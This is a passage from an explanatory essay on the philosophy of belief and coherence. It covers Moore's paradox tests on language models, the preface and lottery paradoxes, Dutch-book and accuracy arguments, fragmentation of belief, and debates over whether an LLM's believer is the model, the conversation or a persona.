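Most of the models did not do this. In one situation, Robin has checked the gate and it looked closed, but a feeling makes her believe that it is open. The ratings from the larger Qwen models, the Gemma models and Claude Haiku implied that she would say the gate is not closed and would not say the Moorean sentence. When asked which situations the Moorean sentence might have come from, the same models included situations of this kind. Zheng and colleagues treated very low ratings as zero and counted the situations in which a model ruled the sentence out. The models wrongly included 27% to 58% of these as possible sources of the sentence when they used reasoning,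 depending on the family, and 2% to 34% when they did not. The two sets of ratings are incoherent, although no single rating contradicts another.

When the sentence came without context, the models named Moore's paradox, or stated that sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence in 70% of their written reasoning texts. In none of the texts did they use Robin's evidence and belief to work out what she could properly assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, but warn that written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produces an answer, and that larger commercial models may behave differently.

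All these questions were about Robin, and a model can judge her sentence correctly without having beliefs about its own beliefs, just as a person can avoid Moorean beliefs without having heard of Moore.

### The preface and the lottery

In the preface to his 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics, Raymond Wilder thanks his colleagues and takes the blame for the book's errors. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, found a puzzle in this. An author believes each claim in his book, or he would have taken it out. But readers have found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes that at least one claim in the new book is false. Each belief seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true. Wilder's book did contain errors, and the 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*.

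Suppose the book makes 100 claims and the author has a credence of 0.99 in each. If the claims are independent, so that the truth of some has no bearing on the others, his credence that all of them are true should be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

His credence that at least one of the 100 claims is false should be about 0.63. With 500 such claims, it would be about 0.993, so he would be more confident that the book contains an error than he is of any claim in it. In both cases his credences obey the axioms of probability. But if he fully believes all 100 claims and the preface, his 101 beliefs are jointly inconsistent, even though any 100 of them could be true together.

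The figure of 0.37 depends on the claims being independent. If all 100 claims came from one source and were either all true or all false, the author's credence that all are true should be 0.99, and he would have little reason to write the modest preface.

The *Lockean thesis*, named by the philosopher Richard Foley, is one way to connect credence with full belief. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) defines it as the view that it is rational to believe a proposition if its probability is above a certain threshold. With a threshold of 0.98, the author of the 500-claim book can rationally believe every claim and the preface.

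In 1961 Henry Kyburg used a lottery to show what follows from such thresholds. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner, and that it is rational to believe anything with a probability of at least 0.99.

1. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99, so it is rational to believe that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket.
2. If it is rational to believe p and rational to believe q, it is rational to believe "p and q". Philosophers call this principle *agglomeration*. Applied repeatedly, it makes it rational to believe that all 100 tickets will lose.
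3. It is also rational to believe that one ticket will win.
4. By agglomeration again, it is rational to believe that every ticket will lose and one will win, which is a contradiction.

A higher threshold doesn't help, because a larger lottery has the same result. For a threshold of 0.999, 1,000 tickets are enough.

Kyburg gave up agglomeration. On his view, a reasonable person may have beliefs that cannot all be true, as long as each one could be true on its own. She can still draw conclusions from each belief separately, because whatever follows from a proposition is at least as probable as the proposition. But when she combines several beliefs, the probability of the conclusion can fall below the threshold for belief.

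The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that challenges this compromise. A logic student has to pick 100 truths from a list on which every sentence is either a logical truth or a contradiction. He believes each of his answers, but he modestly believes that at least one is wrong. If one is wrong, he believes a contradiction, because the only falsehoods on the list are contradictions. If all are right, his belief that at least one is false is itself a contradiction. He seems as reasonable as Makinson's author, but either way he believes a single proposition that could not be true.

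Other philosophers hold that rational full beliefs must be consistent. In 1965 Makinson suggested that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set is not, and that the author must change some of them to make the set rational. He later moved closer to Kyburg. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and looks for criteria for when someone may reasonably keep them.

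Anyone who insists on consistency has to explain which beliefs to exclude. Keith Lehrer proposed accepting a highly probable statement only if it is more probable than every alternative. In a fair lottery, every ticket is equally likely to lose, so the rule doesn't allow anyone to believe that a particular ticket will lose. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) points out that if one ticket is slightly more likely to win than the rest, Lehrer's rule can lead someone to accept that all the others will lose and this one will win, even if its chance of winning is tiny.

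*Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) explains that John Pollock treated the two paradoxes differently. In the lottery, each losing ticket makes the others more likely to win, so Pollock concluded that the beliefs about the tickets undermine one another and that we should hold none of them. The claims in a book do not compete in this way, so the author can keep them all and drop the belief that one is false, though he must then ignore his own record of mistakes. *Probabilistic Acceptance* adds that many real lotteries have independent tickets and still produce the paradox, so Pollock's distinction does not separate the cases as he intended.

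Philosophers often present a problem as a few plausible claims that cannot all be true, and then look for the false one. Kyburg's critics also ask why, if inconsistent beliefs are acceptable, we shouldn't just believe all the claims. Kyburg could answer that it depends on how many claims are involved. If four claims are inconsistent, the mistake is among those four and is worth finding, whereas an author whose whole book is inconsistent has very little idea where to look.

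### Credences of 0.7 and 0.6

Someone with a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.6 in not-p is incoherent, because the two credences sum to 1.3 instead of 1. Neither credence is wrong on its own, and she may have no full belief about p, so her full beliefs may still be consistent.

One argument against such credences uses bets. As with the credences of 0.75 and 0.30, she is sure to lose money if she bets at these prices, because one-dollar bets on p and on not-p cost her $1.30 together and return $1. If her credences were 0.4 and 0.3 instead, a bookmaker could buy both bets from her for 70 cents and collect a dollar. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, some set of bets guarantees a loss whenever the betting prices break the axioms of probability, but no finite set of ordinary bets does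 when the prices obey them.

The same prices can guarantee a gain. If the person with credences of 0.7 and 0.6 sells both bets instead of buying them, she takes in $1.30 and pays out $1. Alan Hájek answers that people should accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Coherent people can then take a sure gain too, but only incoherent people are exposed to a sure loss.

A harder case is a person who must price a bet on a complicated formula that is, unknown to her, a logical truth. The probability axioms require a credence of 1, and any lower price exposes her to a sure loss. But when she has no proof, a credence of 0.5 seems more reasonable than certainty.

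Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, objects that losing money shows only that incoherent credences are imprudent, while beliefs should be judged by how well they represent the world. He treats a credence as an estimate of a proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. One estimate can be better than another even if neither is exactly right. If a baseball player gets five hits, three was a better estimate than two.

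One measure of how far credences are from the truth is the *Brier score*, which a meteorologist introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts. To calculate it, take the difference between each credence and the truth value, square the differences and add them up. A lower score is better. (Joyce averages the squares, which halves every score here but doesn't affect the comparison.)

| Credences in p and not-p | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
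|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 | 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

The second pair is more accurate whether p is true or false. It comes from taking the excess of 0.3 and subtracting half of it from each credence. For any credences a and b in p and not-p, the same adjustment lowers the score by

(a + b − 1)² / 2

The improvement is 0.045 in the example, and it is above zero unless the credences sum to 1. Coherent credences allow no such improvement, because any change to them that lowers the score if p is true will raise it if p is false.

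Coherent credences are not always more accurate than incoherent ones. If p is true, the coherent pair 0.1 and 0.9 scores 1.62, far worse than the 0.45 for the incoherent pair 0.7 and 0.6. The argument shows that the person with 0.7 and 0.6 could have done better without learning anything about p.

The result also depends on how we measure inaccuracy. If we add up the differences without squaring them, both pairs score 0.9 if p is true and 1.1 if p is false, and no coherent pair does better in both cases. Joyce therefore has to show that a reasonable measure must behave like the Brier score in certain respects, and he gives six axioms to do so. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, replies that Joyce's argument for one axiom is invalid, that his argument for another has a false premise, and that the conclusion does not follow without these two axioms. Joyce later agreed that he had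 not justified all of his conditions well, though he also thought they were stronger than he needed.

Researchers can do the same arithmetic with probabilities obtained from a language model, though whether those are credences is a further question.

### Which belief to give up

Suppose Ann believes that the shop is shut on Mondays and that today is Monday. Then she sees people walking out of it with fresh bread. Her two beliefs entail that the shop is shut today, but she would be foolish to conclude that it is. She should give up one of those beliefs, but logic does not determine which, as with the three sentences about Tweety.

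Gilbert Harman concluded from cases like this that philosophers had confused deductive logic, which is about relations among propositions, with the theory of reasoning, which is about how people should form, keep and revise their beliefs. He wrote that "logical principles are not directly rules of belief revision". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* discusses his view.

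Logic still bears on what to believe, because people want their beliefs to be true and at least one belief in an inconsistent set is false. Harman could accept this but doubt that logic has a special role in reasoning, since zoology also helps people avoid false beliefs without its laws being laws of reasoning.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) asks whether norms of coherence apply to language models at all. It makes a similar point, that such a norm may require a believer to change contradictory beliefs but not provide a method for doing so.

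### Is coherence a demand of its own?

Philosophers also disagree about why incoherence is a fault. John Broome and Alex Worsnip think rationality requires coherence in its own right, whatever reasons a person has for each belief. Niko Kolodny and Benjamin Kiesewetter think people should respond correctly to their reasons, and coherence is at most a by-product of doing so.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that favours the first view. Ali believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. These beliefs entail that he can fly, but they don't give him a good reason to believe it, because he has no good reason to believe that he is Superman. Broome argues that if unsupported beliefs could give such reasons, every belief would justify itself, since every proposition entails itself. If Ali also comes to believe that he cannot fly, his new belief is true and well supported,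 but it makes him irrational in a further way. Broome and Worsnip can say that he now violates a requirement of coherence.

Broome goes further than Worsnip and holds that coherence is all there is to rationality. He imagines Lois, who is about to eat fish that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but she doesn't know about it, so she isn't irrational if she eats the fish. Broome infers that rationality depends only on what is in a person's mind. His opponents reply that rationality concerns only the reasons that a person's evidence makes available, and Lois has no evidence of salmonella.

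Worsnip recognises both kinds of requirement. He and Daniel Fogal argue that responding badly to evidence is a different fault from incoherence. In their example, a baseball fan overestimates the strength of her evidence and believes that the Orioles will win today. Her belief is unreasonable, but it doesn't conflict with anything else in her mind, since she thinks her evidence is good enough.

On Kiesewetter's account, a person's mental states are incoherent if at least one of them must lack adequate support from her reasons, whatever her situation is. For instance, no evidence could adequately support both the belief that the shop is shut and the belief that it is not. Anyone who believes both has therefore made a mistake about her reasons, even if we can't tell which belief lacks support.

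Credences provide a possible counterexample. Suppose the evidence about p is slightly vague, so that a credence of 0.6 or 0.61 in p would be reasonable. A credence of 0.4 or 0.39 in not-p would then be reasonable too. Someone with 0.61 in p and 0.4 in not-p has two reasonable credences, but they sum to 1.01. If that is incoherent, the fault lies in the combination and not in her response to the evidence for either credence. Defenders of Kiesewetter's approach can deny that evidence ever permits more than one credence. They can also say, as Errol Lord suggests, that once she adopts 0.61 in p, her reasons change and no longer permit 0.4 in not-p.

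Kolodny rejects requirements of formal coherence as such, including the requirement to have consistent beliefs. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Structural Rationality*, he accepts a requirement against *akrasia*, which includes believing something while also believing that one's evidence does not support it.

On Kiesewetter's account, Makinson's author isn't incoherent if his evidence supports each of his 101 beliefs, because none of them has to lack support. Someone who thinks consistency is a separate requirement must either call the author irrational or restrict the requirement, perhaps to small sets of beliefs that obviously conflict.

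## How much coherence a believer needs, and who the believer is

Ali is irrational if he believes both that he can fly and that he cannot. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that a system has no beliefs at all if its states fit together badly enough. If they are right, many contradictions in a language model's answers could be evidence that the model believes nothing. But the contradictions could also mean that the answers came from more than one believer.

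### Coherence as a condition of having beliefs

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict and make sense of its behaviour. If Ann wants bread and believes the shop is shut, we can predict that she will go home. If we added that she also believes the shop is open, we could equally predict that she will go in. Beliefs compatible with whatever she does don't explain her behaviour, so an interpreter has to look for beliefs that mostly fit together.

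In 1973 Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences a speaker accepts and when, but acceptance depends on both what the sentence means and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. If a speaker accepts "Blik" whenever it rains, the word may mean that it is raining, or it may mean that it is dry and the speaker is always wrong about the weather. Davidson held that the interpreter can make progress only by assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. On his view, if no interpretation makes a creature's beliefs largely consistent and true, we have no reason to think that it has beliefs.

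The word "largely" allows for exceptions. Davidson later accepted that someone can believe p and also believe not-p, though he denied that anyone can believe the single proposition "p and not-p". He explained how the two beliefs can coexist by supposing that a mind has somewhat separate parts.

In 1974 David Lewis posed the similar problem of how to work out, from all the physical facts about a man called Karl, what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis held that Karl's beliefs should be ones that his experience gave him reason to form, and that his beliefs and desires together should give him good reasons for what he does. A real person will not meet these conditions perfectly. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, describes a view in Lewis's spirit on which a person's credences and desires are the most natural ones that approximately match the bets she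 would make.

For Daniel Dennett, a thing is a believer if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. In one of Dennett's examples, a boy sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass. A customer gives him a quarter, and the boy hands back a dime and a penny, two cents too little. He might believe that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that a dime and a penny make 13 cents. Further questions might help, but Dennett thought there may be no exact truth about what the boy believes at the point where his thinking goes wrong.

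The boy still believes that he is selling lemonade. A language model that contradicts itself about the date of a battle might likewise have no belief about that date but still have beliefs about other things.

According to the strictest form of interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires only if its behaviour satisfies all the axioms of decision theory. One axiom is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Goldstein thinks this form is probably too strict, since people may break that axiom too. He imagines an organism that does what best serves its desires in 95% of its decisions and chooses at random in the rest. The best explanation of its behaviour still mentions its beliefs and desires.

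Goldstein doubts that language models can be defended in the same way. He argues that their incoherence comes from how they select words, so their token probabilities explain their outputs better than beliefs and desires with some added noise. But one good explanation need not exclude another. Dennett argued that Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone would still miss a real pattern, the one that lets an ordinary person predict from a phone call that a guest is coming to dinner. If we can predict a model's answers by attributing beliefs to it, its token probabilities do not rule out those beliefs, just as our neurons do not rule out ours.

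Other theories of belief also require some coherence. Jerry Fodor, a representationalist, holds that beliefs are internal representations that cause one another in ways that mostly follow good reasoning. Eric Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, holds that a person believes something if she fits the ordinary stereotype of someone who believes it, which includes usually drawing the obvious conclusions. Goldstein suggests that a model might be coherent enough to fit this stereotype if it behaved coherently as often as people do.

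### What complete coherence would cost

No finite believer can be completely coherent, if that means believing everything that follows from her beliefs. If the shop is shut, then the shop is shut or it is wet outside. It also follows that the shop is shut or it is wet outside or Paris is in France, and we can go on adding clauses forever.

Checking a large set of beliefs for consistency is also hard. The simplest method is a *truth table*, which has one line for each combination of true and false simple sentences. Two simple sentences, such as "The shop is open" and "It is wet", need four lines, and n simple sentences need 2ⁿ. The beliefs are consistent if they are all true together on at least one line.

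In the 1980s the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. He let it run for 20 billion years, an estimate of the age of the universe at the time, and calculated that a set of beliefs with 138 logically independent propositions would still defeat it. His figure is right if a proton is 10⁻¹⁵ metres across, so that each line takes about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds:

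20 billion years ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds

(6.3 × 10¹⁷) / (3.3 × 10⁻²⁴) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁴¹ lines

2¹³⁷ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁴¹, but 2¹³⁸ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁴¹

The computer could finish the table for 137 propositions but not for 138. With current estimates of 13.8 billion years for the age of the universe and about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres for the diameter of a proton, it would fail at 136.

But a truth table is a slow method. Computer scientists call the general task *satisfiability*, which means deciding whether some combination of truth and falsity makes every sentence in a given set true. In the version called 3-SAT, each sentence joins at most three simple sentences or their negations with "or", as in "The shop is shut, or it is not Monday, or the sign is wrong". As of August 2026, the best general method took time proportional to about 1.307ⁿ, where n is the number of simple sentences (Lacker 2026, *Solve 3-SAT faster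 than O(1.307^n)*). For 138 simple sentences, this is about 10¹⁶ steps, ignoring some factors that the formula leaves out, and would take a computer about four months at a billion steps a second. Every 26 additional simple sentences would multiply the time by about a thousand.

Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s that satisfiability is *NP-complete*, and 3-SAT is too. We can easily check a proposed solution by seeing whether it makes every sentence true. A *polynomial* method, whose running time stays below some fixed power of n, would greatly improve on searching for solutions. A polynomial method for 3-SAT would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

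For about 25 years, many researchers also relied on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, the time needed for the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows at least as fast as cⁿ, for some fixed number c greater than 1. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog in a post called "The Exponential Time Refutation". Anthropic published its own refutation within hours. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method as roughly

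exp(n / √log n)

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n this is less than cⁿ for any fixed c above 1. It still grows faster than every fixed power of n, so the method is not polynomial. Taken literally, with natural logarithms, the formula is below 1.307ⁿ only when n is more than about 1.1 million. The real threshold depends on constants that the formula omits. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, a Polish news report, says the practical effect is very limited for now.

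These limits concern the worst cases. According to lecture notes from MIT, programs often solve satisfiability problems efficiently in practice, although some problems still take them exponential time. The task is harder than 3-SAT in other respects, because sentences such as "All birds fly" need a logic with "all" and "some". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every set of sentences in that logic whether the set is consistent.

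Cherniak concluded that having beliefs requires only *minimal rationality*. A believer must draw some of the conclusions that follow from her beliefs and remove some of the inconsistencies that arise. The library fails this test because it does nothing with its contradictory histories. Doyle's truth maintenance system arguably passes, since it traces contradictions in a database and helps remove them. Few people would say that the database has beliefs, so minimal rationality may be necessary but not sufficient for belief.

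### Lewis on Nassau Street

Lewis once had three inconsistent beliefs about Princeton: that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan describes how someone with these beliefs might behave. If someone asks Lewis which way is north, he points across the street when he is on Nassau Street and along the track when he is on the train. In both places he says the street and the railway are parallel, and he walks at right angles to one to reach the other.

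Egan objects that saying Lewis simply had all three beliefs at once would not explain what he does. In each place, Lewis acts like someone with an ordinary, consistent map, though the two maps conflict. He does not act as if Princeton had an impossible layout, and it is hard to say how anyone would. He doesn't choose directions at random, for example.

Lewis explained this by saying that his beliefs were divided into separate *fragments*. In the fragment that guided him on the street, both the street and the railway ran east–west, while in the one that guided him on the train, both ran north–south. Both fragments included the belief that the street and the railway were parallel. Lewis wrote that his whole body of beliefs appeared "now as one consistent corpus, now as another". On this view, called *fragmentation*, one believer can hold several separate bodies of belief, each consistent and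 each guiding behaviour in its own circumstances.

Someone with fragmented beliefs may believe p in one fragment and q in another without believing "p and q". Kyburg also rejected agglomeration, the principle that someone who believes p and believes q should believe "p and q", but he did so because of how probabilities combine. Lewis's beliefs stay separate because he does not use them together.

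Robert Stalnaker also used separate bodies of belief, or fragments, to explain why people miss the consequences of what they believe. If p is in one fragment and "if p then q" is in another, the believer may never conclude q. He described a shrewd chess player who cannot explain how to play. In Egan's version, Ron plays expertly in a common room while sincerely giving terrible advice to classmates at other boards. One fragment guides his moves and another guides his advice. Because he does both at the same time and in the same place, his surroundings alone cannot determine which fragment guides what he does.

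Egan applies the idea to information that a person has but cannot always use. Lucille cannot name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but if someone asks whether it was Gretl, she says, "Yes, of course". Both questions require the same information. On Egan's account, different fragments guide her two responses, and only the second contains that information. If the models that Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned had beliefs at all, they could be described in a similar way, since they could use a fact in only one direction.

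In another of Egan's examples, a power cut turns off a man's television, so he goes upstairs to check his email on the computer. He knows that the computer needs mains electricity, and slaps his forehead when it does not turn on. Egan thinks that to account for such cases, a theory must specify what each fragment contains, and also which behaviour it guides, in what circumstances, and which new evidence changes it.

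Egan thinks fragmentation isn't always a fault. A person who forms some beliefs unreliably may do better to keep them from affecting everything else she thinks. For example, a student convinced by a philosophy class that nothing causes anything might rely on that belief in the seminar but on her ordinary beliefs when she plays billiards.

### When fragments explain nothing

If we can add as many fragments as we like, any behaviour will look consistent. Egan takes this worry from Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo. Suppose a program answers the question "Is the shop open?" by tossing a coin, and says "yes" at 9:00 and "no" at 9:01 and 9:02. We could say that it has one fragment for 9:00, according to which the shop is open, and another for the next two minutes, according to which it is shut. A theory that adds fragments this freely would only list what the program did.

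We can measure how much such a theory rules out. Suppose someone asks Lewis which way is north ten times on the street and ten times on the train, and he always points either along his route or across it. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of answers. If he has one fragment for the street and one for the train, and each fragment settles the answer, the theory allows only four of these sequences. If he can have a different fragment for each question, the theory allows all of them, and no answers he gives could show that we were wrong about his beliefs.

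Egan describes two ways to limit the number of fragments but doesn't choose between them. We could require each fragment to correspond to something in how the believer's mind stores information. Or we could rely on the general standards for interpreting behaviour and add a fragment only if it improves the explanation.

A researcher could decide in advance what separates a language model's fragments and then test new cases. If the model says that a shop is open whenever the question is in English and shut whenever it is in French, however the question is worded, then two fragments explain its answers and predict the next one. If the answer changes unpredictably whenever someone adds a comma, fragments don't help explain or predict it.

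Egan also asks when fragments stop being parts of one believer. If one set of beliefs controlled a person's actions by day and another did by night, we might say that two agents were taking turns with one body.

### The model, the conversation and the persona

If Ann believes that the shop is shut and Bo believes that it is open, their beliefs contradict each other, but neither has inconsistent beliefs. Similarly, two conflicting answers from a language model are evidence of an inconsistent believer only if both express beliefs of the same believer. A company may run one model for thousands of users at once, on many computers, so it is not obvious what that believer would be.

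Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare the candidates for the believer. The first is the model itself, defined by its design and weights. They report that the philosopher David Chalmers gave three reasons in 2025 for rejecting this candidate: the model is an abstract object, which could exist even if no computer ever ran it; it does not change during a conversation; and it behaves so differently in different conversations that no coherent set of beliefs and desires fits it.

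A particular piece of hardware is concrete, but it is an even less natural candidate for the believer. A service may send one message in a conversation to a computer in New York and the next to one in Texas. A single processor may also work on several conversations at once. Treating hardware as the believer would split one conversation among several believers and assign parts of unrelated conversations to the same one.

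This leads to the proposal that the believer belongs to a conversation. Philosophers call the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware, a *virtual instance*. If a service changes models partway through a conversation, for example to one that reasons for longer, a second virtual instance takes over. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers prefers the *thread*, which continues through such changes. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition of a thread as a series of instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before it. Chalmers attributes only "quasi-beliefs" to threads and leaves open whether they have real beliefs.

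Beckmann and Butlin think a change of model produces a new mind. As a model processes each token, it stores numbers that it can use when it processes later ones. When Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, processes the 101st token, it draws on these numbers through 64,000 separate links to the previous 100 tokens. Some of the information that passes through these links never appears in the text. When researchers at Anthropic gave Claude a line ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyming line, its activations represented "rabbit" before it wrote any of the new line, which was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

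Suppose the service switches to a different model after the words "His hunger". The new model receives the words but cannot use the old model's stored numbers, so it computes its own and may produce a different rhyme. If the service instead moves the same model to another computer, that computer usually has to recalculate the numbers, but they come out almost identical and the plan for "rabbit" returns. Beckmann and Butlin use this difference to argue for virtual instances over threads. They also use the stored numbers against Jonathan Birch, who argues that no mind lasts from one step of a conversation to the next, because only the transcript and similar weights connect the steps.

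The choice between a thread and a virtual instance may matter less for a belief the model has already stated. If the first model wrote that the shop opens on Sundays, the second will have that sentence in its context and may rely on it. On Chalmers's view, the same interlocutor continues, while on Beckmann and Butlin's, the second model is more like a nurse who starts a shift by reading the previous nurse's notes.

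A *persona* is a stable character that a model can adopt, with its own typical beliefs, values and traits. The most familiar one is the helpful assistant. In some long conversations where users ask a model about its experiences, it starts to describe itself as conscious. Chalmers calls this persona "Aura".

Beckmann and Butlin tested how a persona lasts from one turn to the next. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had taken on the persona Aura. Without changing any of the words, they shifted the numbers stored for the model's own earlier turns by about 15% towards those typical of the assistant. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered model always called itself a "language model". On twelve other questions, the average score fell from 5.5 to 2.1, on a scale from 0 for the assistant to 9 for Aura.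 This was a small experiment with one model, but it suggests that the stored numbers, as well as the words, help to maintain a persona.

There are two ways to identify believers with personas. On the *instance-persona view*, a believer is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two believers. One difficulty is that Aura can still use everything the assistant learned earlier, and people usually say that a person survives even a drastic change of character if her memories remain.

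On the *model-persona view*, a believer consists of the mechanisms in a model that produce one persona, wherever they are active. If a user loses her account and brings back the persona Aura in a new chat, she has found the same believer again, even though the new Aura remembers nothing of the old conversation. The view also depends on whether personas have natural boundaries. If characters blend gradually into one another, there may be no fact about whether two chats contain the same one.

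Congdon objects that a model's apparent beliefs can reverse at once if a user tells it to play a villain. He thinks beliefs that one prompt can reverse are better described as predictions about what a character would say. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from shallower roles, citing experiments in which a model told to play Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refused harmful requests. An actor who says on stage that the earth is flat does not contradict what she says at home, and a model playing a role may not be contradicting itself either. Congdon's objection has more force when nobody has asked the model to play a role and a small change in the prompt still reverses its answers.

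*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that attributing beliefs to a character is an efficient way to predict a conversation, and that on a view like Dennett's this is enough for the character to have those beliefs. It also argues that a character can remain the same when several models take turns producing its words, which Beckmann and Butlin would deny.

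*This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes research that also considers other options: all the running copies of a model together, a series of its versions, and a model combined with its tools and surroundings.

Goldstein draws a simpler distinction, between the *agent of the model* and the *agent of the context*. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and we ask a model for the probability of A, of B, and of "A or B". If we ask each question in a new chat, the model has no access to its other answers, so the third probability may not equal the sum of the first two. If we ask all three in one chat, a capable model that has already answered 30% for A and 40% for B can calculate that the third answer should be 70%. So the agent of the context could be coherent even if the agent of the model is not.

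It isn't clear how strongly this kind of coherence supports the claim that a model has coherent beliefs. Goldstein compares it to the case of a person who bets coherently only when she remembers her earlier bets. Perhaps her first bets give her coherent beliefs, or her beliefs stay incoherent and her memory keeps them from affecting her later bets. In a comment on a post by pauldfr, Goldstein prefers to treat each conversation as a separate agent and calls the search for one set of beliefs for a whole model misguided.

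We can divide believers too finely, just as we can fragments. Congdon suggests that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens. If every token had its own believer, no believer would last long enough to contradict itself, and a model that answered at random would count as many perfectly consistent believers. Beckmann and Butlin say that Goldstein and Harvey Lederman therefore look for entities with fairly simple and coherent sets of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely.

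### A "yes" in one chat and a "no" in another

Suppose a chatbot tells one user that a shop is open on Sundays, and in another chat the same model tells another user that the shop is closed then. Whether one believer gave both answers depends on what the believer is.

| Candidate for the believer | Did one believer give both answers? |
|---|---|
| The model | Yes |
| The hardware | Only if the same machine processed both chats |
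| A conversation | No |
| A persona within one conversation | No |
| A persona across conversations | Yes, if the same persona was active in both |

Even where the table's entry is "yes", the believer may not hold two contradictory beliefs. If both users typed exactly the same question, the answers may differ only because of sampling, in which case the conflict is not evidence of two conflicting states in the weights.

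The users may instead have given the model different information. Perhaps one wrote that the shop had just extended its hours, and the other that it had reduced them. The weights did not change, so if the model formed beliefs from these messages, those beliefs must be in the activations or the context of each chat. If the believer is a conversation, there are two believers with different evidence, and each may be reasonable.

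If the believer is a persona across conversations, one mind believes p in one chat and not-p in the other. Beckmann and Butlin accept this consequence and compare the chats to branches of one mind. They say that contradictory beliefs in different branches are no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. In both cases, different experiences explain the different beliefs. But a person's new belief usually replaces the old one, while the two chats can continue side by side. The persona is closer to Lewis in Princeton, though Lewis could compare his two maps and correct one. The persona cannot do this across separate chats unless someone passes information between them.

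The wording of the questions can also cause the answers to differ. One user may ask, "It's open on Sundays, isn't it?" and the other, "It's closed on Sundays, isn't it?" If the model agrees with both, it may have no belief about the shop's Sunday hours, only a tendency to agree. A researcher could then ask in each chat where to buy bread on a Sunday. If the model recommends the shop in the first chat and warns against it in the second, each answer at least affects what the model says later in that chat. If it recommends the shop in both, its agreement that the shop is closed had little effect even in the second chat.

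When both answers come from one conversation with one persona, and the service doesn't change models, they come from the same believer on every account except those on which the believer is the hardware or lasts for only a single token. Even so, the beliefs may not be inconsistent, because the believer may have changed its mind, as Ann did when her neighbour told her about the sign. To show that they were inconsistent, a researcher would need evidence that the believer still held the first belief when it acquired the second.

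Tests in separate chats and tests within a single chat can therefore give very different results. A model might say the shop is open in 60% of chats and shut in the other 40%, but never change its answer within a chat. A researcher who examined one chat at a time would find no contradictions, but if she compared pairs of chats, she would find that 48% of them disagreed.

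## Consistency in a model's answers

A researcher who counts contradictory answers treats each answer as a full belief. To test whether a model's credences are coherent, she instead needs a number for each proposition. She can calculate one from the model's token probabilities, ask the model to write one, or infer one from its decisions. Each of these methods is a *readout*, and two readouts of the same model can give different numbers.

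### From "yes" to a credence

Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to calculate a credence from token probabilities. They start from the idea that the more strongly a model believes p, the more probable "yes" should be as its answer to "Is it the case that p?" This suggests a simple definition, where cr(p) is the model's credence in p:

cr(p) = P("yes" | "Is it the case that p?")

Suppose someone asks a model, "Is it the case that the shop is shut?", and the possible replies have these probabilities:

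- "Yes" has 0.50, and other ways of assenting, such as "Indeed" and "I couldn't agree more", have 0.10 between them.
- "No" has 0.16, and other ways of dissenting have 0.04.
- Replies that do neither, such as a statement that an AI model cannot address such matters, have 0.20.

The simple definition gives a credence of 0.50. This is too low because it does not count "Indeed", which expresses the same answer as "Yes". Hofweber and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the words and phrases that express assent. The total, which they call as(p), is 0.60 here. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

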